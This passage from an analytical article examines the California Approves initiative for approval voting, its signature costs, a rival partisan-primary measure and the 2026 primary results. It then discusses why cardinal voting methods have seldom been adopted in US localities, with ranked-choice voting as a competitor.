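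Winger (2026) reported in *California Initiative for Approval Voting* that California Approves had permission by November 19 to start collecting signatures. It needs 546,651 valid signatures within 180 days to reach the November 2028 ballot, its target. About 62 percent of Seattle Approves' signatures were valid, and about 70 percent of those for the Eugene measure. At those rates, California Approves would have to collect between 790,000 and 880,000. By the time it submitted its signatures, Seattle Approves had spent about $7.50 on each, counting all its costs. At that price, the California signatures would cost around $6 million.

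The group says approval voting would add no administrative cost, but King County's estimate for Seattle does not support so strong a claim. It also says that a candidate with 51 percent support and 49 percent opposition would no longer be safe from a rival with 55 or 60 percent approval. In a top-two primary, however, both candidates would normally advance, and the majority could still elect its favourite in November.

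In July 2026 the state cleared another group to collect signatures for a competing initiative, also for the 2028 ballot, that would bring back partisan primaries (Gotta, 2026, *Effort to repeal California’s top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying*). If voters passed both, there would probably be no top-two primary left for approval voting to improve.

Republicans have the most obvious reason to oppose approval voting. In June 2026 the two leading Republicans, Steve Hilton and Chad Bianco, won 34.9 percent of the vote between them, so Hilton could have reached about that level if all of Bianco's voters had also approved him. Tom Steyer, the Democrat who finished third, would have passed that level with approvals from just over a third of the people who voted for the other three leading Democrats. Xavier Becerra would have needed fewer additional approvals. Approval voting would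 have made a November election without a Democrat much less likely, but it could easily have produced one without a Republican.

### Why so few places have adopted cardinal methods

Brams and Fishburn blamed the early failures to adopt approval voting on a lack of insider support. In 1987, the North Dakota Senate passed a bill to use approval voting in certain statewide elections, but the House did not. Brams also testified to legislators in New York and Vermont without success. Later campaigns suggest that insiders matter less for adoption than for what happens afterward. Fargo's supporters got around a reluctant commission with a petition, and Oakridge voters rejected STAR despite the city administrator's support, although in Seattle the council put the winning alternative on the ballot. North Dakota's legislators later overruled Fargo.

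Incumbents' self-interest explains only part of this resistance. Seattle's council members backed an alternative that will also change their own elections, and most of the North Dakota legislators who voted for the ban had no stake in Fargo's commission races.

Competition from ranked-choice voting better explains the result in Seattle. Brams and Fishburn noted in 2003 that the Center for Voting and Democracy, now FairVote, had about ten staff and resources that few academics could match. By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved 57 of 72 local measures to adopt ranked-choice voting between 1965 and October 2025. Voters in Fargo, St. Louis, Seattle, Lane County, Eugene and Oakridge approved only two of six measures for cardinal methods. Some advocates of cardinal methods have also opposed ranked-choice voting. In Sass, *Testimony Against HB 2004*, a board director of the Equal Vote Coalition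 asked Oregon's legislature to reject a ranked-choice bill. But Lane County's measure lost in 2018 without a rival on the ballot, and Crosscut reported that Clark and San Juan counties in Washington rejected ranked-choice voting on the day Seattle chose it.

The lack of a track record hurts cardinal methods, and each defeat leaves the next campaign with no new elections to cite. State bans add to the problem by ending experiments such as Fargo's, but they can't explain why so few elections used cardinal methods in the decades before 2022, when no state had a ban. A campaign can still win without a track record, since Fargo adopted approval voting by a wide margin when no American city had used it.

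Fargo and St. Louis had a more visible problem than the places that rejected the change. Fargo had just elected a commissioner with 22 percent of the vote and no runoff, and St. Louis had in effect chosen a mayor with 32 percent in a party primary. Seattle, Lane County and Eugene already had second rounds, which made weak winners less likely and the case for change harder to see. Six measures are too few to prove that this made the difference. California also has a second round, but its 2026 primary gave campaigners a vivid example of how a lockout could happen. None did, and campaigners will have to keep voters interested in the risk until 2028.
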